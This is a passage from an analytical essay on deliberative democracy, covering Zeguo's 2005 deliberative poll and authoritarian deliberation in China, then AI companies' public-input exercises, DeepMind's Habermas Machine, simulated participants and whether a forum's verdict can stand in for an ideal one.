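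Even if opinions drifted back, this wouldn't prove that the deliberation had been poor. A Republican who learned in Dallas that undocumented immigrants pay taxes might forget it by the spring, or return to friends and news programmes that never mention it. Her opinion at the end of the weekend could then be better informed than her later one. Or she might have been swayed by a friendly group and judged the issue more sensibly at home. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask her months later both what she thinks and what she remembers.

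## Deliberation under one-party rule in China

Most of the forums described so far took place in countries with the freedoms of expression and association that Cohen requires, so their results can't show how much a forum depends on those freedoms. China offers a test, because some of its local governments have run deliberative polls and budget meetings under a party that limits the press and can't be voted out.

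### The 2005 poll in Zeguo

Zeguo is an industrial township in Wenling, a prosperous part of Zhejiang province in eastern China. About 120,000 permanent residents and as many migrants lived there in 2005. Local officials had drawn up a list of 30 infrastructure projects, including roads, bridges, parks and sewage works, costing 137 million yuan in total. They expected to have about 40 million, enough for ten to twelve of them. The township's leaders promised to fund the projects that a deliberative poll ranked highest. Fishkin, He and colleagues, who helped prepare the poll, describe it in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (2010).

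| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Briefing | A committee of party and propaganda officials set up a group of experts, who studied the projects and drafted material with arguments for and against each |
| First survey, March | Organisers drew 275 names from the household registration list, and 269 people rated the projects from 0 to 10 |
| Discussion, 9 April | 257 people attended for one day. In 16 groups led by local high-school teachers, they discussed the projects and wrote questions for panels of competing experts |
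| Second survey, same day | 235 people rated the projects again in a confidential questionnaire |
| Decision | The local People's Congress, the township's legislature, approved the results, and the government built the top 12 projects and none of the others |

About 93% of the people drawn by lot in Zeguo in 2005 turned up, whereas Climate Assembly UK invited 30,000 households and got 1,748 volunteers, about 5.8%. The Zeguo organisers paid participants 50 yuan (about $6), but Fishkin and colleagues also attribute the turnout to a legacy of authoritarian rule, under which people are expected to take part in public activities when asked. Frenkiel (2020), in *Participatory budgeting and political representation in China*, writes that people drawn by lot in Zeguo could not opt out. If that was already true in 2005, the organisers avoided self-selection by restricting people's freedom to stay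 away. Courts also require jurors to attend, so compulsory attendance need not prevent people from speaking freely.

The sample still had gaps. Two thirds of the participants were men, because the organisers let households choose who answered the questionnaire. The registration list presumably also left out most of the migrants, who used the same roads and sewers as registered residents. Later polls drew individuals from the electoral list, and the organisers eventually added a group of migrant workers.

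### Opinions, knowledge and influence

The average ratings of 12 projects changed by more than chance would easily explain. These are some of the largest changes.

| Project | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage treatment for the whole township, early stage | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Sewage treatment in Danyan | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| Sewage treatment in Muyu | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Wenchang Main Avenue, a road through several villages | 8.3 | 9.2 |
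| Shuangchen Road, second stage | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Wenchang Park, second stage | 5.2 | 3.5 |

Depending on the project, only 81 to 167 of the 235 participants gave a rating both times, so the averages may leave out the people who found the projects hardest to judge.

Fishkin and colleagues rated how widely each project would benefit the township, from 1 to 5, and found a correlation of 0.655 between that rating and the change in participants' support. They conclude that participants became more public-spirited. The ratings involve some guesswork, since the paper's appendix gives the second stage of Wenchang Park a 2 in one place and a 4 in another. Self-interest could also explain the correlation. A villager who learned that untreated sewage could pollute her own family's water would support a treatment plant for her family's sake, and the plant would benefit her neighbours anyway.

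Participants also answered four questions about the township, such as how many parks it had and how fast its revenue had grown. The average share of correct answers rose from 31% to 42%, while guessing alone would have produced about 24%. Participants who knew the most at the end tended to have changed their ratings more than others on village roads, the township's image and cultural heritage. Support rose most clearly for sewage treatment, but the link between knowledge and changes in ratings on that topic was too weak to distinguish from chance, not surprisingly, since none of the questions was about sewage.

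To check for elite influence, the researchers sorted the projects into ten categories and asked whether the sample had moved towards the initial views of its more privileged members. It moved away from the men's initial average in six categories, from the better educated members' in five, and from the entrepreneurs and merchants' in eight. This is only weak evidence against domination, because the privileged groups' initial averages were often almost the same as the whole sample's. On sewage treatment, for example, the men's initial average was 8.30 and the whole sample's was 8.29.

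The paper's test for group polarization appears to contain a mistake. The paper reports that groups moved further from the neutral midpoint in 47.5% of cases, about what chance would produce. But that figure is based on no group having done so on sewage treatment, although average support rose from 8.3 to 9.2. If all 16 groups became more favourable, the overall figure would be 57.5%.

None of these checks covers the officials, who were the most powerful people involved. The best evidence about them is that the results surprised Jiang Zhaohua, the township's party secretary. He had not expected participants to rate environmental projects so high, or roads and projects meant to improve the township's image so low. If they had mainly tried to please him, they would probably have rated the projects differently.

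### Authoritarian deliberation

Baogang He, a co-author of the Zeguo study, and the political theorist Mark Warren call this combination *authoritarian deliberation*. In their account, deliberation is a way of influencing people by exchanging reasons, without threats, payments or deception. Democracy concerns power, including the power to vote, organise and hold officials to account. The two usually support each other, but *Authoritarian deliberation* (He and Warren, 2011) argues that they are distinct, so rulers can let discussion influence a decision without giving up control of who decides. Zeguo's residents chose the projects, but they could not have removed Jiang if he had broken his promise.

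According to an updated account, *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren, 2017), rulers can use a forum to learn what people want, draw protest into a setting they control, spread the blame for painful decisions, and protect officials against suspicion of corruption. This last motive fits Zeguo, where Frenkiel reports that much of the money came from land revenue that officials could spend at their discretion. Jiang said of the poll that although "I gave up some final decision-making power, we gain more power back", because residents saw the choice as legitimate.

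He and Warren describe two paths China could take. On the first, forums make one-party rule more durable. They absorb discontent one district and one policy at a time, and officials stop them from spreading to subjects that matter more to the party.

The second path leads gradually to democracy. People who have had a say come to expect one, which makes it hard for officials to take it away. Officials gain legitimacy from a forum only if they include the people whose cooperation they need and give them some influence. Regular forums acquire fixed procedures. When discussion reveals a real conflict of interests, officials can't credibly claim a consensus, so they hold a vote. Each step is plausible, but He and Warren knew of no country that had become democratic this way, and they expected the first path to prevail in the short term.

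### Wenling's budget meetings

The people of Zeguo deliberated about construction projects again in 2006, about demolition and rehousing in 2007, and about the township's whole budget in 2008, according to Study Times, a Communist Party newspaper. In 2008, 75 of the 97 deputies to the local People's Congress watched the discussion and then adjusted the budget.

Xinhe, another township in Wenling, developed a different model. Its participants, mostly deputies, officials, business people and other volunteers, question the government about its budget before the congress votes. In the first year, they got the government to cut 200,000 yuan from a plan to replace its vehicles and spend the money on running water. In *Participatory Budgeting*, Fewsmith credits such meetings with reviving normally inert local congresses, but notes flaws in the reform and obstacles to spreading it.

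Other townships mostly copied Xinhe because Zeguo's method was more complex and expensive. Zeguo kept random selection but stopped following the strict rules of deliberative polling after 2009. By the time of Frenkiel's 2013–2020 fieldwork, it was drawing 200 ordinary residents and another 100 people from a separate pool of village officials, entrepreneurs, lawyers and other local notables. The organisers wanted the second pool to improve the discussions, but it gave a third of the places to an elite. The congress has also rejected the participants' results three times. It may be starting to use its own judgment, but the rejections also mean that residents have lost the near-binding power they had in 2005.

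Elsewhere, local governments have tried forums on more contentious matters. Haining, also in Zhejiang, created a pool of 100 jurors, 40 of them ordinary citizens, to judge disputes between petitioners and the authorities. Petitioners choose jurors from the pool, and the city has to announce the votes on the spot. Yanjin county in Yunnan let randomly selected citizens propose changes to the budget as well as vote on it.

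### Survival under Xi Jinping

Since Xi became party leader in 2012, the government has tightened political control while officially encouraging "consultative democracy". Wenling's budget meetings have survived. For *Policy capacity matters differently over time* (2025), Yan, Wu and colleagues interviewed officials and others involved, and found that political support mattered most at the start but has since weakened. Trained staff, standard procedures and regular funding now keep the meetings going in what they call an "increasingly constrained political climate".

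The official account is more positive. In *第一视点丨听民声 解民忧 聚民智*, an article on a state-media site, Shen, Dai and Zhao (2025) report that the 2025 process covered the budgets of 77 departments, towns and urban districts. As an example of its influence, they describe a resident, chosen by lot, who persuaded the tourism bureau to spend another 100,000 yuan publicizing two local geological sites. They also stress Xi's praise for the meetings when he was Zhejiang's party secretary. The article confirms that the practice continues, but a successful request for tourist publicity is little evidence of whether residents can challenge an important decision.

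These developments fit the first path better than the second. *Consolidating Authoritarianism with Limited Democratic Governance*, a study of Wenling's budgeting from 2008 to 2015, argues that the central authorities let the budgeting continue because it restrained local officials and eased tension between them and residents.

Evidence on how participation affects residents is more mixed. *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China* (Wu, Mai and colleagues, 2025) studied communities within a budgeting programme that reaches over 20 million people. According to a summary in the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025), residents in communities with the programme took part in more civic activities and were more satisfied with national policies. They also saw more need for the central government to improve, averaging 1.80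 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.61 in the control communities. The programme did not make people more likely to petition or to tell officials what they thought. Higher expectations are an early step on He and Warren's second path, but so far these residents do not seem to have pressed those in power to meet them.

### Conditions inside and outside the room

Zeguo's organisers could control what happened on the day, but each of the five conditions for ideal deliberation also depends on something they could not provide.

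| Condition | What Zeguo's organisers provided | What depended on the political system |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A random sample with very high attendance | Whether people left out could organise and demand a place |
| Balanced information | Arguments on both sides and competing experts | Whether journalists or independent groups could expose a gap in the briefing |
| Equal voice | Small groups with trained moderators | Whether members could raise a subject that the party had closed |
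| Freedom from pressure | A confidential questionnaire | Whether someone who criticised an official was safe afterwards |
| Decision by reasons | A promise to fund the highest-ranked projects | Whether residents could punish officials for breaking it |

It is hard to tell how far fear limited the discussion, because the study reports no measure of what people left unsaid. Local officials watched but did not take part. A participant could safely prefer sewage works to a road, because officials had proposed both. Suggesting that an official's relative stood to profit from the road would have been riskier. The confidential questionnaire protected her ratings but had no place for that accusation, and the other participants could not consider it if nobody dared to make it.

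Silence can also have other causes. At a Wenling budget session, the Taipei Times (2010) found low-level tension but "little outright debate", and an organiser complained that Chinese legislators at every level don't debate. To change such habits, officials in Chengdu, in south-western China, distributed two million copies of a manual that encourages villagers to speak up at local budget meetings even when they disagree with the party secretary. But Frenkiel notes that these meetings aim at consensus and leave little room for emotion, which officials regard as a sign of backwardness. Someone whose land the government has taken may find it hard to explain her case without emotion.

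The party limited participants' influence more firmly by choosing the options. Officials had designed all 30 projects in Zeguo, so they would get 12 of their own proposals whatever the participants decided. A resident who wanted to compensate farmers for lost land, for instance, could not vote to spend the money on that. The surprising result therefore shows that participants had real influence over how the projects were ranked, but not which projects they would have proposed themselves.

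The limits on topics have changed over time. In 2005, officials at a workshop in Beijing dismissed He's suggestion of citizens' juries for petitions as too idealistic, because they considered petitions a matter of national security. Within about ten years, several local governments had set up such juries, and forums were debating demolition, land seizures and compensation. But He and Warren report that the authorities under Xi forbid discussion of "constitutional" or "liberal" democracy. Officials decide when a topic becomes acceptable, and citizens can't use a forum to contest that decision.

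The absence of organised opposition affects deliberation even on permitted topics. Farmers who suspect that a new road mainly serves factory owners may need to share what they know, hire an engineer and find out how other towns handled the problem. If the authorities discourage them from organising, they arrive at the forum as separate individuals with a vague suspicion. Even if a good moderator gives each of them a turn to speak, they lack the argument they would have worked out together.

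The claim that the forum was deliberative although the regime was not is therefore fairly credible for the question put to participants in Zeguo. They compared sewers, parks and roads, learned a little, and reached a result that the leadership hadn't expected. The claim would be much less credible if they had been asked whether the party secretary should control the money at all. The more an honest answer threatens the people in charge, the more a forum depends on protections that its organisers can't provide.

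### Agendas in democracies

Defenders of the Chinese forums can reply that sponsors restrict the agenda in democracies too. Staff in British Columbia ruled out a larger legislature, and members of the French climate convention could not reject the target they had to meet. The restriction on Zeguo's participants looks similar, and their government carried out all their main choices, which the French government did not do for the convention.

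This comparison is fair when limited to the deliberation itself. A list of options distorts a result in the same way whether a party secretary or an elected minister wrote it. It would be a double standard to dismiss Zeguo's ranking because officials drew up the list while treating the French proposals as the people's free choice.

The comparison fails because people in a democracy can do more about the restriction. An opponent of the French target could attack it in a newspaper, campaign with others or vote for a party that promised to scrap it. In British Columbia and Ireland, the public could also reject the final proposal in a referendum. Someone in Zeguo who objected to the list had far fewer ways to challenge it and more reason to fear the consequences. The outside checks in a democracy can expose an omission that a forum's members never noticed, so people there have a better chance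 of discovering that the forum reached the wrong answer.

These checks work only if people use them. If a town in a democracy holds a small forum on its parks and no journalist or political party pays attention, the participants may depend on the organisers' list and briefing as much as Zeguo's did, although, unlike them, they can safely complain about it afterwards.

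## Forums and AI mediators used to set norms for AI

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, according to *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, a notice of a technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr. Some projects brought people together to discuss how AI systems should behave, while others collected votes, rankings or short statements from people who did not communicate with one another. Collecting opinions shows a company what people already think, but ideal deliberation requires that people can change their minds in response to one another's reasons, which they can do only through discussion.

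| Exercise | Who set the question | Who took part | What they did | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | Meta, with Stanford | 1,545 people in four countries | Discussed 38 proposals | None on a deployed model |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and a non-profit partner | About 1,000 Americans | Voted on statements and added their own | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude |
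| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked AI responses individually | Changes to OpenAI's rules for its models |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Companies, with Stanford | 503 people in the US and India | Discussed the use of AI agents | None on a deployed model |
| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | A university chose the subject and members chose the issues | 40 residents | Deliberated for four days | None on a law or a model |

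### Deliberative polls for AI companies

In October 2023, Meta used a weekend-long deliberative poll on Stanford's online platform to ask what principles should guide the way generative AI deals with users. Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for the forum. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, count 1,545 participants, compared with 1,529 in the analysis of opinion mixing. The 38 proposals covered matters such as whether chatbots should tell users that they are bots, use emotional cues or serve as romantic partners.

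The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its online panels, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. It invited 3,974 of them, and about 39% came. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, but 59.5% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. In a Pew Research Center survey that July, 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The two questions differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

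YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, sex and education, but this weighting can't correct for an excess of chatbot users within each demographic group. This matters because participants who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious, for example about letting chatbots be offensive. Those differences mostly narrowed during the forum.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in every country. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points, so participants did not simply become less critical. But all 12 topics concerned how chatbots should behave or how people might use them, so someone who thought Meta should not release chatbots at all had little chance to express this in a vote.

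In November 2025, Stanford held a forum with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences instead of inferring them from location or language.

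Neither account names a product that any of the companies changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's priorities. A forum that confirms what a sponsor already planned may have been worth holding, but it doesn't show that the forum influenced the sponsor. Delay is also a problem because companies are in effect settling these questions now by deploying agents, as the Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that advised the forum, points out in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

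Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the same method on legislation in October 2025. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about proposals in Colorado's consumer AI act. The act concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI. The proposals came from a state law rather than from companies considering their own products.

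### Votes, rankings and rules for models

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. The teams produced prototypes, but OpenAI had said in advance that the results would not bind it. A separate project with OpenAI combined voting with discussion. According to a transcript published by PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, a survey of 1,000 Americans helped set the agenda for an online deliberative forum. This gave the public some control over the questions.

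Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 what the principles should be. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own on Polis, a website that groups people who vote alike. They did not discuss the statements with one another.

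The researchers turned statements with broad support across the groups into a public constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. They trained an experimental model on it, which did about as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics and showed less social bias. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle from this project about respect for people with disabilities. Public input therefore reached a deployed model, although Anthropic decided which principle to adopt.

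OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people judged example responses instead of reading the document. Each participant considered 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

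The 80% figure depends on one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly using another AI system. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI notes that participants judged cases in isolation, so they might favour allowing erotica without considering children's safety. In a discussion, another participant could have raised that concern.

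OpenAI said it would put the adopted changes into the next version of the Spec, but it did not measure whether any deployed model then behaved differently. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

Of these exercises, the two with the clearest effects involved no discussion. This may be partly because a company can turn rankings and one-sentence principles into rules or training data fairly directly, while a forum's conclusion that agents need "safeguards" in finance leaves engineers with much more to decide. Anthropic and OpenAI also designed their exercises around documents they already used to shape their models, so they had an obvious place to put the results.

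### Public assemblies on AI

The Swiss assembly gave its members more control over the agenda. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that organisers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were interested and available for all four days in November 2025. The organisers then chose 40 of them by weighted lottery. People who placed themselves at 8 to 10 on the political scale, towards the right, made up 11.2% of those who answered the question about political position, 6.8% of the volunteers and 8.1% of the final group.

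Members reduced eight clusters of issues to five and wrote 20 proposals, some addressed to politicians and others to society at large. They asked for a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI. They deliberated without using AI, and on average viewed it more favourably at the end than at the start.

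Much of the assembly members' information came from the host, EPFL. Marcel Salathé, who directed the assembly's introduction to AI, was a professor at the EPFL AI Center and spoke on two of the four days. One proposal was for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL as an example recipient. Members may have had good reasons for this, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But they could notice bias only in what they heard, and might not have noticed if arguments for spending the money elsewhere were left out.

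The final report, published in February 2026, calls the proposals a working basis for further reflection. It records no change to a law or an AI model.

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a shorter event, a one-day "stakeholder assembly" held in Edinburgh in spring 2026. Its 99 members came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. They recommended a legal test of public benefit before private companies can use Scottish health data, and a permanent citizens' assembly on AI for the UK. Stakeholders can contribute knowledge that a random sample lacks, but many also have professional interests in the result. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what the public would accept, which may be why they also wanted a citizens' assembly.

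Both events were also limited to people in one country, whereas companies deploy the same models in many. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists proposals for wider participation, including a global assembly chosen by lot and a network of local dialogues that feed into one report. A network would let people speak their own languages, but someone would have to combine their results, and the local groups could not question one another.

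### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed an AI mediator to do that kind of combining. The Habermas Machine drafts a statement that people who disagree can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it mainly on British political questions, but organisers could use the same procedure for AI norms. It takes about 15 minutes per question:

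1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A program treats the predicted rankings as votes and selects the best candidates. The members then rank these themselves.
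5. Each member privately criticises the winning statement.
6. The machine drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms. The members rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the best revision.

Suppose five people consider whether a chatbot may tell users which political party suits them. Under statement A, it may if the user asks. Under statement B, it may compare the user's views with each party's programme but not recommend a party. Under statement C, it should refuse to discuss the matter.

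| Member | Predicted ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Asha | A, B, C |
| Bruno | A, B, C |
| Carla | B, C, A |
| Dev | C, B, A |
| Elif | C, B, A |

B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins although only Carla ranks it first. The voting rule also prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. Dev might then object that a comparison favours parties with detailed programmes, and a revised statement could require the chatbot to point out where a programme doesn't address an issue.

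The predictions determine which statements people see. If the second model wrongly predicted that Carla preferred C to B, C would beat both other statements by three to two. The group might then never see B, even though a majority would have chosen it over either alternative.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

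In the main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the original between 64% and 68% of the time. In a further experiment, participants ranked revisions that used their criticisms above new statements that ignored them, which suggests that people did not prefer the revisions just because they had put effort into criticising the first version.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points, as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth discussion. It did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

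Much of this effect may come from private mediation itself rather than from AI. The researchers found a similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, although this analysis was exploratory.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Where groups disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. A text analysis estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority. The analysis only placed each text on a scale between the two sides, so it can't show whether a statement preserved the minority's reasons.

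A representative sample of 200 people from the UK discussed nine questions in a virtual citizens' assembly. Opinions on Brexit did not change, but there was some evidence that opinions on five of the questions moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%.

Tessler and colleagues connect these shifts with Habermas's idea that free debate leads people to a common position. They argue that bias in the machine did not cause the shifts, because groups that received more slanted statements were not clearly more likely to move in the direction of the slant. But this test covers only a slant for or against each proposal. The same machine mediated every group, so it could have left the same consideration out of every group's statements, much as a shared briefing can influence several panels at once.

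### What people lose when they never meet

The procedure protects equal voice and freedom from pressure in several ways. Nobody can interrupt, members can state unpopular opinions anonymously, and every predicted ranking counts equally. But Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the model may predict less accurately for people who write non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. Those people would then have less say over which statements appear.

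The machine does not check facts, so balanced information has to come from elsewhere. Even the virtual assembly heard no expert witnesses. If three members of a group believe the same false rumour, the group's statement may include it.

The procedure only partly achieves decision by reasons, because members can give reasons and respond to a draft but can't question one another. If a hospital cleaner writes that the city should bring back the nine o'clock bus, no driver can ask her when her shift ends. A better draft can't supply the answer, because the AI mediator doesn't have that information either.

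*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several 2025 critiques of the machine. In one, Volpe argues that Habermas did not want people to organise deliberation around consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may undermine their freedom to reason together. A program that searches for wording people will endorse may produce agreement without the reasoning that, for Habermas, makes agreement valuable.

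In the original paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of an unresolved disagreement. This is a good defence of the machine as a way to summarise opinion, but it weakens any claim that endorsement shows people accept a norm. Dev could endorse a fair summary of both sides and still think that the chatbot should refuse.

Another critic, Palomo Hernández, points out that the choice of training data, target and voting method reflects a view of what deliberation is for. An earlier version of the machine could weigh everyone's predicted satisfaction equally or consider only the most dissatisfied member. The two rules can select different statements from the same opinions, and computation cannot establish which rule is fair.

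Larger groups create further problems. In the experiments, at most five people wrote opinions, although newer models can read a thousand at once. Tessler and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that statements a machine writes to win approval from so many people might be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether it had invented some of the opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, combining the groups' statements in tens, and then combining the ten results. People could inspect the 111 statements this would produce. But an objection left out of a group's statement would be missing at every later stage unless someone noticed and restored it.

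### Simulated participants

Even with an AI mediator, people must find time to read, write and return to the discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the remaining obstacle and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. If this worked, millions of people could be represented in a forum without attending.

The best evidence for such representatives concerns opinions people already hold. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each transcript. The agents predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey about 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But an agent that predicts someone's current opinion may not predict how a conversation would change it.

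DEBATE, a benchmark that Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues published in 2025, tests this more directly. It compares role-playing language models with more than 2,700 Americans who discussed controversial topics in groups, and includes the participants' messages and private opinions. The researchers found important differences between how simulated and real groups behave, and warned that simulated groups tend to agree too early. Newer models may do better, but these results give little reason to trust a simulated consensus.

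Errors in simulated discussion could also be hard to detect. In a real group, Carla can correct someone who misunderstands her. But if her representative concedes a point she would have contested, the other representatives will respond to the concession, and she may see only the final statement. Organisers could ask her to approve each important move, but this would take much of the time the system was meant to save.

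A safer use of simulation is to test a forum's materials before it begins. Even unrealistic agents can produce useful objections, so organisers could use them to look for confusing questions or arguments missing from a briefing, then let real participants decide whether those arguments are convincing.

### Whether automation weakens deliberative skills

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, objects to simulated deliberation even if its predictions are accurate. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that assemblies also develop people's ability to listen, reason, tolerate conflict and reach a shared judgment, and that these abilities, like muscles, weaken without exercise. Simulating a population can produce a recommendation, but it doesn't give citizens this practice.

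Their paper distinguishes tools that strengthen an ability from tools that replace it by how well people perform once they stop using them. Someone who has trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without it, so the abacus has strengthened an ability. If people perform worse without a tool, it was replacing the ability. By this standard, translation and transcription take little away from participants, because they remove chores and leave the deliberation to people. A program that summarises a discussion and tells members what they think as a group does work that they would otherwise have learned from.

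Chwalisz and colleagues accept some uses of AI. They describe a Japanese tool, Cartographer, that asks assembly members to work out what they think and what they don't yet understand after hearing an expert's talk. The members look at one another's answers before talking. This resembles the written commitments that greatly reduced conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. The tool leaves the discussion to the members.

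The paper's argument is plausible but mostly untested. The paper says it reasons from general principles about a tool's likely effects where nobody has studied them. A tool may also free people to develop other abilities, as the paper acknowledges with the example of calculators, which can make room for more advanced mathematics.

The opposing argument is that few people attend assemblies. If each of the 1,000 or so forums that Chwalisz and colleagues count had 100 members, they would have trained about 100,000 people worldwide. An AI mediator could reach many more people who would otherwise only vote or answer a poll. Users of the Habermas Machine also have to state reasons, read a statement that includes other people's views and criticise it. Someone who would never spend four days at an assembly may get more practice at deliberating this way than they otherwise would.

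Researchers could test whether sessions with an AI mediator are useful practice for deliberating without one. They could randomly assign people to several of these sessions, several face-to-face discussions or neither, and then have everyone discuss a new question without AI. If the AI group listened and reasoned better than the group with no practice, the AI sessions would have helped, even if the face-to-face discussions helped more. If the AI group did worse than the group with no practice, AI mediation, though convenient, would have weakened these skills, as Chwalisz and colleagues fear.

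## Whether an actual verdict can stand in for an ideal one

Suppose a company has to decide whether its chatbot may alert the police when a user threatens to hurt someone. It holds a well-run deliberative poll, and a small majority of participants say yes. If the company treats this as the right answer, and not only as informed public opinion, it relies on an argument like this:

1. A norm is justified if people would accept it after ideal deliberation.
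2. This forum nearly met the conditions of ideal deliberation.
3. Nearly ideal conditions produce nearly ideal results.
4. Therefore, the norm this forum accepted is probably close to the justified one.

A yes and a no might both fail Habermas's test, since some people could object to either. The example therefore uses Cohen's account, in which ideal deliberation can end in a vote.

Philosophers disagree about how ideal agreement justifies a norm. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Cristina Lafont (2020) describes a long debate with Habermas, who holds that agreement in discourse makes a moral norm right. Lafont thinks agreement only indicates that the norm is right. If so, even the ideal verdict could be mistaken, and a forum's verdict is evidence of the ideal verdict, which is itself only evidence of what is right.

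The assumption that nearly ideal conditions produce nearly ideal results is the hardest to check, because nobody has ever observed an ideal result.

### A real experiment in place of a thought experiment

Political philosophers often ask what people would choose in an imaginary situation. In John Rawls's "original position", for example, people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) point out that seemingly trivial changes to the description of such a situation can lead to very different principles. They propose putting real people in conditions close to the morally relevant ones and finding out what they decide.

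Under Fishkin and Luskin's definition, deliberation is a matter of degree. Discussion should be informed and balanced. People should listen civilly, judge arguments on their merits, and consider every view that a significant part of the population holds. A deliberative poll meets these standards better than everyday conversation does, so they claim its result has "some recommending force" for policy makers and, conditionally, for the public.

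The experiment has internal validity if deliberation caused the changes of opinion, and external validity if the rest of the public would have changed in the same way. If it has both, the company would know what the public would think after a weekend like this one. It still wouldn't know what the public would think after ideal deliberation, because any flaw in the briefing that misled the sample would have misled everyone else too.

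Fishkin and Luskin say that researchers don't yet know how much each part of the format contributes. A Danish poll before the 2000 referendum on the euro suggests why this matters. In the weeks before the poll's weekend event, participants discussed the euro with family and friends, and each side learned more of the facts that supported its own view. During the weekend, when discussion was balanced, each side learned more of the facts it had previously avoided. Participants had become better informed before the weekend, but in a one-sided way that might have left some of them further from their full-consideration attitudes.

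### When an improvement makes the result worse

In the invented landfill vote, silencing a bully moved the result away from the ideal one. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the theory behind such cases in 1956 and called it the theory of the second best. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, summarises its main result as being that the effect of any one policy change on a community's welfare depends on the context.

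In the chatbot example, suppose 55% of the public would approve of police alerts after ideal deliberation. The briefing describes false alarms at length but omits attacks that warnings have prevented, which lowers approval by 8 points. A few forceful members who admire the police raise it by 6. The forum approves the rule with 53%, 2 points below the ideal figure. If a moderator restrains the forceful members, approval falls to 47% and the forum rejects the rule.

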